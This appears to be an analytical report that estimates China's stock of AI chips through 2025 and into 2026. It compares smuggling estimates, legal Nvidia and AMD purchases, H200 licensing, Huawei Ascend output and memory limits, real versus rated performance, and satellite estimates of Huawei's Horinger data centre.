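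The resale-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It could count some chips twice. Most sellers whom reporters interviewed said they worked with several distributors, and a chip that one broker sells to another may appear in both brokers' volumes.

### Why averaging the two sides raises the median

Epoch AI takes a weighted average of the draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The two medians are 530,000 and 700,000, and the published combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

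The difference arises because both distributions are lopsided. Suppose each had only three equally likely values: 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million. The median of each would be 500,000. If we average one random draw from each, the nine equally likely results, in thousands, are 300, 400, 400, 500, 650, 650, 750, 750 and 1,000. The median rises to 650,000 because 1 million is further from 500,000 than 300,000 is. The extreme values also become less likely, each with a one in nine chance instead of one in three.

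The same thing happens in the real model, and the narrower interval may be too narrow. Averaging makes sense if the errors on the two sides are independent and partly cancel, but the two sides are rival estimates of the same quantity, and one of them could be wrong. A more cautious method would pick one side at random in each run, which would put the median at around 600,000 and widen the 90% interval to roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

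Epoch AI's statement that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 depends on averaging the two estimates. If both distributions are roughly lognormal, the diversion estimate alone leaves about a 20% chance that the total is below 300,000, and the resale estimate alone leaves about 11%. Averaging them reduces the chance to around 5%. Someone who doubts that the errors in the two estimates cancel should be less sure that the total is above 300,000.

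### Chip counts and chip mixes

The medians below come from Epoch AI's comparison, except for ChinaTalk's own 2024 figures and its combined H100e total.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 140,000 (borrowed) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | not covered | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | not covered | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
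| H100e, 2025 | not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | not covered | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI estimates 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more compute, because it assumes that the smuggled chips were more powerful. For 2024, it estimates that about 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in Grunewald and Fist's model. For 2025, it assumes that about half were B200s or B300s. ChinaTalk's figures average 1.44 H100e per chip, which implies that about 30% were Blackwell chips if the rest were H100s or H200s.

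With Epoch AI's mix of chips, ChinaTalk's 216,000 chips for 2025 would equal about 370,000 H100e. So roughly a third of the gap between the two 2025 estimates comes from the difference in mix, and the rest comes from the difference in the number of chips. The Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment, in which B200 diversions begin in April 2025, provide decent support for the higher Blackwell share. Megaspeed's disputed chips, also thought to be mostly Blackwells, are weaker evidence.

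Epoch AI also publishes figures by quarter, but they contain little extra information. For 2024, it split the annual total according to H100 production one quarter earlier, assigning about 18% to the first quarter and 33% to the last. The growth over that year is therefore assumed rather than observed.

### How far the models confirm each other

All three medians lie well inside each other's 90% intervals, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist, and the resale part of Epoch AI's estimate uses their ranges for the number of vendors and the volume per vendor. If the true average volume per vendor in 2024 was half what Grunewald and Fist assumed, all three totals would be too high. The researchers also know each other's work, and Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for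 feedback.

The diversion estimate is the best candidate for an independent check because it starts from individual cases rather than a count of vendors. Its median of 530,000 is closer to ChinaTalk's 452,000 than the blended figure is. But the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases may overlap, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% quadruples any double counting. Every 10,000 H100e counted twice would add 40,000 to the estimate.

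### Evidence since April 2026

Most of the evidence published since April points to a higher total. The most useful addition comes from customs records rather than vendors or court cases. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025 and finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 140,000 to 180,000 H100e, depending on the price per chip. Malaysia would then account for roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. This is consistent with that estimate, but also with a total of 400,000 or a million H100e.

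Grunewald recounts a report of 240,000 banned chips linked to a Megaspeed executive, which is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. If those chips are separate from the 157,000 on Epoch AI's list and arrived before 2026, the alleged chips total 397,000, or 85% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. That detection rate is higher than Epoch AI considered likely, so the estimate would probably have to rise. If the 240,000 include every chip already on the list, the rate is a little over 50% and the median could stay the same.

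Adding newly discovered cases to the list and dividing by 25% again would be a mistake, because the model already assumes that about three-quarters of the smuggling was still hidden in April 2026. New cases raise the lower end of the range first, since the total can't be smaller than the amount investigators have confirmed.

The largest published figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Tom's Hardware, in *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, but the number is probably somewhat lower. The Supermicro servers would need over 100 megawatts for about 80,000 chips, or at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million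 chips. With the same mix of models, they would come to about 2.1 million H100e, well above the top of Epoch AI's interval.

The two estimates cover different periods. SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026, and much of the public evidence behind it concerns that year. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. They infer that many of the machines hold AI chips because the average price of servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia rose steeply that year, to between $350,000 and $450,000. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, and outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis's private data. At $31,000 per chip, $11 billion would buy about 350,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 for all of 2025. This is decent evidence that smuggling grew in 2026, but much weaker evidence of how many smuggled chips China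 had at the end of 2025.

Nvidia's statement about Megaspeed is the main evidence for a lower total. In the worked example, removing Megaspeed cuts the diversion estimate from 608,000 to 435,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25%. The resale estimate doesn't depend on Megaspeed, so the blended median would fall by less. The total through 2025 is more likely to be above 660,000 than below it, mainly because of the reported 240,000 chips. If that report is wrong or mostly describes shipments in 2026, the case for a higher figure is much weaker.

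Epoch AI has not published a revised total. It added the smuggling estimate to its chip ownership data on April 30, according to its *Changelog* (2026), and its *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of its work that runs to November 2026, still gives the median as 660,000.

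## Foreign chips that China bought legally

By the end of 2025, Chinese customers had legally bought almost two million AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, with about as much compute as 463,000 H100s. These purchases are much easier to count than smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for legal purchases is 395,000 to 570,000 H100 equivalents, while the top of its interval for smuggled chips is seven times the bottom.

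The table shows ChinaTalk's count, which uses Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,400 |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to late 2023 | 121,000 | 38,200 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to late 2023 | 116,000 | 116,400 |
| Nvidia H20 | after the 2023 rule, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 223,700 |
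| AMD MI308X | same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 462,700 |

H20s make up three-quarters of the legally bought chips but just under half of their compute. The average legal chip is equivalent to 0.24 H100e, compared with about 1.4 for the average smuggled chip in Epoch AI's estimate. Smugglers could therefore match the compute of the legal trade with far fewer chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggled compute is almost the same as its total for legal compute, and Epoch AI's median is about 40% higher.

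Other foreign chips add little to China's AI compute. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are typically tied to those companies' own platforms, and Intel's Gaudi line has no confirmed Chinese buyers.

### What Nvidia cut from the A800 and H800

Nvidia made the A800 and H800, its China versions of the A100 and H100, comply with the 2022 rule by slowing the links that join chips inside a server. Those links carry 600 gigabytes per second on the A100 and 900 on the H100, but 400 on both China versions.

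Slower links matter because training splits a large model's work among many chips, which have to keep exchanging results. But engineers can often run these exchanges while the chips do the next calculation. Suppose each training step needs 100 milliseconds of calculation and 30 milliseconds of exchange on H100s. On H800s, the exchange would take about 68 milliseconds, which is still less than 100, so the step would take no longer. If the exchange took 60 milliseconds on H100s, it would take 135 on H800s, and each step would be at least a third longer.

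The H800's slower links reduce performance less when engineers arrange the work well. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the chip was good enough to train a large model. Counting an H800 as a full H100 slightly overstates its performance, but probably not by enough to change the national total much.

### Why the H20 suits inference

To meet the 2023 rule's limit on arithmetic performance, Nvidia cut the H20 to 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100. It kept the H100's fast links between chips. The H20 also has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes instead of 80), and its memory is faster (4,000 gigabytes per second instead of about 3,350).

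This suits inference because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does about two operations with each one. Suppose a model's 50 billion parameters take up 50 gigabytes. For a single user, an H20 reads them in 12.5 milliseconds and an H100 in about 15. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H20 generates about 80 tokens per second and the H100 about 67.

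The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once. One pass through the model's parameters can produce a token for every user, but each extra user adds arithmetic. In this example, the H20 is faster with up to about 44 simultaneous users. With 300, the H100 is almost seven times as fast.

The example leaves out the memory that long conversations take up, which favors the H20, and the processing of long prompts, which is mostly arithmetic and favors the H100. An H20 can therefore do the inference work of anywhere from 0.15 to more than one H100, depending on how a company uses it. For training, which is usually limited by arithmetic, 0.15 is a reasonable figure.

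### The AMD figure is probably too high

The MI308X was AMD's equivalent of the H20, but ChinaTalk's figures imply that each one counts as 0.66 H100e, more than four times as much as an H20. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 rule, because AMD sold the MI308X to China without a licence until April 2025. The rule's limit on total processing performance was 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800 on that measure, so a chip with 66% of its performance would score about 10,500, more than twice the limit.

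A chip just under the limit would count as about 0.3 H100e. The 32,500 MI308Xs would then come to at most 10,000 H100e instead of 21,500, which would lower the legal total by about 2.5%.

### How analysts turn company accounts into chip counts

Nvidia reports revenue by type of business and by region, but not how many chips of each model it sold in each country. The basic way to estimate that number is to divide the revenue from a chip by its average price, so an error in the assumed price causes an error in the count. If Nvidia had sold $18 billion worth of H20s, for example, that would mean 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each or 1.2 million at $15,000.

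Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each model exist worldwide, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The dataset puts all mainland Chinese customers into one category, so it can't show how many chips Alibaba or ByteDance owns.

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so nearly all of their sales belong in the Chinese total. The A100 is harder to count because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, and an analyst has to estimate China's share. Raising that estimate from 20% to 25% would increase the Chinese A100 count by a quarter. Nvidia's regional figures help only a little, because at the time Nvidia reported sales by the customer's billing location, which could differ from where the chips ended up.

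ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of its interval to uncertainty about the A100. Other chips must account for some of it, because removing every A100 from the count would still leave about 400,000 H100e, which is above the interval's lower end of 395,000. The upper end also allows for an MI308X order that Alibaba was still waiting for.

### H200s and Beijing's limits in 2026

In 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to limit legal imports. The US had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 H200s. But by the time President Trump agreed to the sales, Beijing was already encouraging companies to use Chinese-designed chips, according to ChinaTechNews'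 *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

China approves H200 imports case by case. James reported in August that most of each company's US-licensed allowance has to stay outside the mainland. In November, two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

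An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as one H100e. The published figures differ widely because they describe different things:

| What the figure describes | H200s |
|---|---|
| Most that the US would allow (ten companies, 100,000 each) | 1,000,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's China sales, August to October 2026 | about 77,000 to 96,000 |
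| Arrived in mainland China by November 2026 | about 40,000 |

The last figure is Grunewald's estimate from November 11, which is consistent with press reports. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, and several large internet companies had each obtained about that many by November. Four deliveries of that size would total about 40,000.

Six days after Grunewald's estimate, Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That was about 2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, $107.6 billion. At $31,000 per chip, the average price in the Supermicro case, $2.4 billion would buy 77,000 H200s. That average includes many B200s, which cost more, so the H200's price may have been lower. At $25,000 each, it would buy 96,000.

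This doesn't show that Grunewald's estimate is too low, because Nvidia's accounts group Hong Kong with China, and a chip sold "to China" could still be in a Hong Kong warehouse. But if each of the ten approved companies received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000, so the number on the mainland could plausibly be twice Grunewald's estimate. Adding 40,000 H200s would increase the legal stock by about 9%, and adding 100,000 would increase it by about 22%.

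The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia reported under $890 million in H200 sales to China in the quarter to July, bringing the total for the two quarters to less than $3.3 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sales, or had recorded it under another region. The two unnamed sources could also be wrong.

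If the stockpile is real, Beijing's decision on whether to release it matters more than any other change in the legal trade. Releasing 600,000 H200s would more than double the legal stock and add almost as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The smuggled share would fall even if smuggling continued at the same rate. For now, the chips are outside the mainland and don't count as in-country compute.

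Nvidia looks unlikely to deliver more chips to China in the short term. Its sales forecast included no licensed chips for China. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive in November, didn't explain why the company had stopped shipping them or say whether the halt would be permanent.

### IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips

A count from the market research firm IDC seems to contradict the idea that the legal market is nearly closed. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier but still the largest share of the market.

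Few of these can have been licensed H200s, because deliveries had barely begun by mid-July, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). H20 sales had not resumed.

IDC did not specify which models it counted or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Press accounts of the report don't mention whether it counts grey-market chips, meaning those that reach buyers outside Nvidia's authorised sales. There are several ways to explain the total:

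- IDC may count weaker cards that need no US licence, such as the L20, an inference card that Nvidia designed for China.
- It may count smuggled chips, for example by surveying companies that sell or install servers in China.
- It may count H20s that Nvidia sold before the ban but that server makers delivered later.
- It may include chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad.

IDC was probably counting a wider range of products than ChinaTalk and Epoch AI do, including many weaker cards. Its reported 44% fall to 678,000 implies about 1.2 million Nvidia shipments in the first half of 2025. If those had all been H20s, about four-fifths of all the H20s China has bought would have arrived in those six months, even though legal sales stopped in April. Smuggled chips can't account for much of the 1.2 million, since Epoch AI's median estimate for all of 2025 is only 280,000.

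Smuggling alone is also unlikely to explain IDC's 2026 count, because smugglers would have had to bring in chips at almost five times the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025. Even the suspicious server trade that SemiAnalysis identified in 2026 would account for only about half of IDC's total, and some of that trade came after June. IDC's count could still include a substantial number of smuggled chips, but we can't tell how many from the published figures.

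Nobody can convert IDC's count into compute without a breakdown by model. The 678,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100e if they were all as powerful as H20s, and about 1.7 million if they were all B200s. Adding IDC's count to estimates of legal and smuggled chips could count many chips twice. IDC's count is compatible with Grunewald's figure of 40,000, which covers only H200s that entered the mainland after the US allowed their sale.

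## Chips made by Huawei and other Chinese companies

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had supplied AI chips with a combined rated performance equal to about 904,000 H100s, according to ChinaTalk. That is twice ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled compute and about 36% more than Epoch AI's. But many of these chips contain foreign parts, some of which Huawei obtained in breach of US export controls. The chips also often perform below their ratings in use.

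### The stock at the end of 2025

| Chip or maker | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,800 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
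| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 |

Huawei's two chips provide 77% of the compute. The average domestic chip has a rated compute of 0.37 H100e, and the average smuggled chip has nearly four times as much, about 1.4 H100e.

ChinaTalk's 90% interval is wide, from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, mainly because it is uncertain how to convert Chinese chips, especially Huawei's, into H100 equivalents. The counts for some of the smallest makers stop in mid-2025, but doubling the counts for the last five makers in the table would add only about 37,000 H100e.

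The number of 910Cs matters much more, and published figures for it differ by a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs. But IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. If the stock of 910Cs were that small, the domestic total would fall to about 635,000 H100e, slightly below Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

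The higher figure is more likely. According to TechNode, IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of 2025. If Huawei shipped only 300,000 910Cs that year, plus the roughly 150,000 910Bs in Patel and colleagues' figures, its total would be about 450,000 chips, and its shipments would have had to fall by half after June.

### How scarce memory limits output

A 910C combines two identical logic dies with eight stacks of HBM, according to Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The 910B has one die and half as much memory. To make these chips, Huawei needs enough dies, enough memory and a packaging line that can join them without ruining too many.

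SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for Huawei. A single defect can spoil a die, so larger dies have lower yields. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would at the same defect rate. About 18% of the 910C's dies would work at that rate, compared with 35% of the smaller dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. These figures are illustrative, not SMIC's actual yields, but the difference in yield is probably why Huawei chose to shrink the dies.

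Even with poor yields, SMIC can make more dies than Huawei has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that with unlimited HBM, China's advanced factories could support over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They expected 250,000 to 300,000 if the only HBM available was Chinese.

Huawei got through 2025 on imported memory. Epoch AI estimates how much of it was left at the end of the year as follows:

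1. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. If Huawei got 80%, it had 10.4 million.
2. From late 2024 through 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. The finished chips contain 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei used 7.6 million.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

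Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it assumes that smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. That leaves enough memory for about 430,000 910Cs in 2026.

After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight per chip. Epoch AI later estimated that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would supply Huawei with enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. The 950DT is weaker than the 910C on paper, so the first estimate allows for at least 190,000 H100e and the second for only about 120,000.

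Epoch AI's model assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity only at the end of 2026 and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without those two assumptions, its estimate would be four times as high.

Recent reports give little reason to think that it is too low. Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, an advanced generation of the memory, although only 20% to 30% of its output worked. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes production in small quantities. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Either a Chinese supplier has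 made more progress than these reports suggest, or some of Huawei's HBM is foreign.

### Foreign parts in domestic chips

Huawei also relied on foreign logic dies. Patel and colleagues report that it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a front company, Sophgo.

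SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and about 1.05 million 910Cs. The chips in ChinaTalk's count contain 1.9 million dies (600,000 in the 910Bs and 1.3 million in the 910Cs), and making them would have taken about 2.4 million if a fifth of packages failed. The TSMC dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei made through 2025.

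TSMC dies probably did not go into every Ascend chip, because SMIC was also making Ascend dies at the time. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and Samsung or SK Hynix memory in the 910C, but opening a few chips cannot show how many others have the same parts. Patel and colleagues say only that output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

Most of the foreign memory reached China legally. The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance from December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million of the 11.4 million stacks it supplied directly between those dates. Patel and colleagues say that after the deadline two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that contained HBM. Epoch AI estimates the volume from unusual jumps in the two companies' revenue and calls the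 result highly speculative.

Huawei could not have made 910Cs with TSMC dies without breaking US rules, but they are not smuggled chips, because no finished chip crossed the border. Counting the TSMC dies as illicit compute could move much of Huawei's total out of the domestic category.

### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. In the H100e column below, each 950 of either version counts as about 0.5 of an H100, and each 910C counts as 0.77.

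| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, more than two-fifths of which would depend on foreign HBM. The 950PR does not use HBM, but its memory is half as fast as the 910C's. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which needs more arithmetic and less memory bandwidth than generating text.

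Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4% of that computing power, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives 4% for 2026, although it deliberately assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips.

IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of 2026, or 28% of all AI accelerators shipped in China. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That is possible, since Huawei did not plan to release the 950DT until the fourth quarter, but shipments could fall short.

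Judging by Nvidia's 34% share, the whole market was about 2 million units in those six months. T-Head's 7% would then be about 140,000 chips, Cambricon's 5% about 100,000, Kunlunxin's 4% about 80,000 and Hygon's 3% about 60,000. For the full year, the research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese chip suppliers would take 56% of the country's AI server market and internet companies' own designs another 23% (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*), but neither these shares nor the six-month ones measure compute.

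### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027, the 970 in late 2028, the 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030. US controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, so its best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips. Until 2030, Huawei will have to rely mainly on larger packages with more silicon.

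In September 2026, Huawei presented a faster schedule that aims for seven times the performance over two generations, partly by designing the chips for lower-precision calculations (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The Ascend 990 should be the first Ascend with stacked logic dies. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser dies in 2028. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind.

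Huawei also plans to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. But any two chips in an Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share connections. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how much this sharing slows the chips down.

Memory should become less of a constraint as CXMT expands. Epoch AI breaks down the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

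gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much compute. In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces about 100 times as much. Huawei would then make just under 1 million H100e a year. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That much HBM would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling it implausible.

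### Rated and real performance

H100e ratings are based on peak speed, which no chip sustains. Huawei's Ascend chips are also weaker than Nvidia's on most of what the ratings leave out, such as memory speed, connections and software.

*MindVL* (2025), which describes a model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, reports that the Ascend 910B has slower memory than comparable Nvidia chips and that the cards exchange data at 64 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A800 and H800 exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second, even though Nvidia deliberately slowed them. Huawei's own engineers had to work around similar limits when they designed the large model described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). They chose its shape partly to reduce data movement, which Ascends do badly, relative to arithmetic, which they do well.

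Software causes further losses. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and developers have to adapt it to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two large models on 16 Ascend 910s. Yu had to make twelve changes to the vendor's code and switch off several speed optimizations that caused crashes or wrong results. Under sustained load, hardware-level faults repeatedly stopped the service. The second model matched its reference scores only after a lot of engineering, which showed that the chips could do the work correctly. This was a single machine running new and unusual models, so Yu's problems may be worse than average.

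Better software could recover some of the lost performance. In *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for optimising the small programs that run on a 910C, the best rewritten versions ran between 1.17 and 3.29 times as fast as the starting versions, depending on the task. Speeding up one small program speeds up a whole model much less, but these gains suggest that existing Ascend code often underuses the chip.

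The evidence on training AI models with Huawei's Ascend chips is mixed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Smaller runs have gone better. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small model on 128 Ascend 910B chips for about 28 days, with jobs resuming within minutes after failures.

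The strongest evidence in the chips' favour comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without having to go back to an earlier saved version. In Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an estimate of the required compute makes the claim plausible:

- LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10²⁵ operations.
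- Meituan said the chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and points to the 910B or something similar.
- At 30% of peak speed, the rate Huawei reported for an earlier run on about 6,000 Ascends, and with time lost to failures, the training would take about 33 days.

Meituan's training run is strong evidence that domestic chips can train a large model. But Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed, so it is weak evidence of how efficiently domestic chips can train one. If the 50,000 chips were 910Bs, their combined rated compute was equal to that of about 17,000 H100s.

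Cunningham also models how many Ascends it takes to match one Nvidia GB300, a Blackwell chip rated at about 2.5 H100e.

| Chip and use | Ascends per GB300, by H100e rating | Ascends per GB300, modelled in use |
|---|---|---|
| 910C, training | about 3.3 | 8 to 10 |
| 950DT, training | about 5 | 8 to 10 |
| 950DT, inference | about 5 | 2.9 to 3.3 |

The 950DT does better at inference than its rating suggests because its memory is about as fast as an H100's. The 910C may do somewhat worse than its rating, which is 77% of an H100. DeepSeek researchers put it at 60% for inference, according to a press report that Lockwood quotes on a personal website.

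For training, the ratings look much too high. If a GB300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, a 910C does the work of about 0.25 to 0.31 H100s. China's 650,000 910Cs would then equal roughly 160,000 to 200,000 H100s for training, instead of 499,000. These ratios come from a model, not side-by-side tests, but they fit with how Chinese labs use their chips. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading lab, still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. A smuggled Nvidia chip is therefore probably worth more for training, relative to an Ascend, than a comparison in H100e suggests.

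### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images give some idea of how Huawei uses its chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its compute in three steps:

1. They identified the cooling equipment on each building and worked out how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts. They excluded a zone with few cooling towers, because AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones.
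2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above cooling towers and coloured blurs that indicate spinning fans. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, with about 170 megawatts between them.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and installation.

The result is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. It is less than the 141,000 H100e that the alleged Supermicro scheme would have brought into China if every server had arrived.

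The images cannot show which chips are inside or how many racks are full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, which is the figure for the wider development zone. The study takes its chip types from Epoch AI's own sales estimates, so it is only a partial check on them. It does show that the estimates are plausible, since Horinger would need about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026.

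Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open in late December 2026, bringing the campus to 104,000 H100e. Another building, designed for 100,000 Ascend 950s, could raise that to 141,000 in early 2028.

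## Foreign chips rented from data centres abroad

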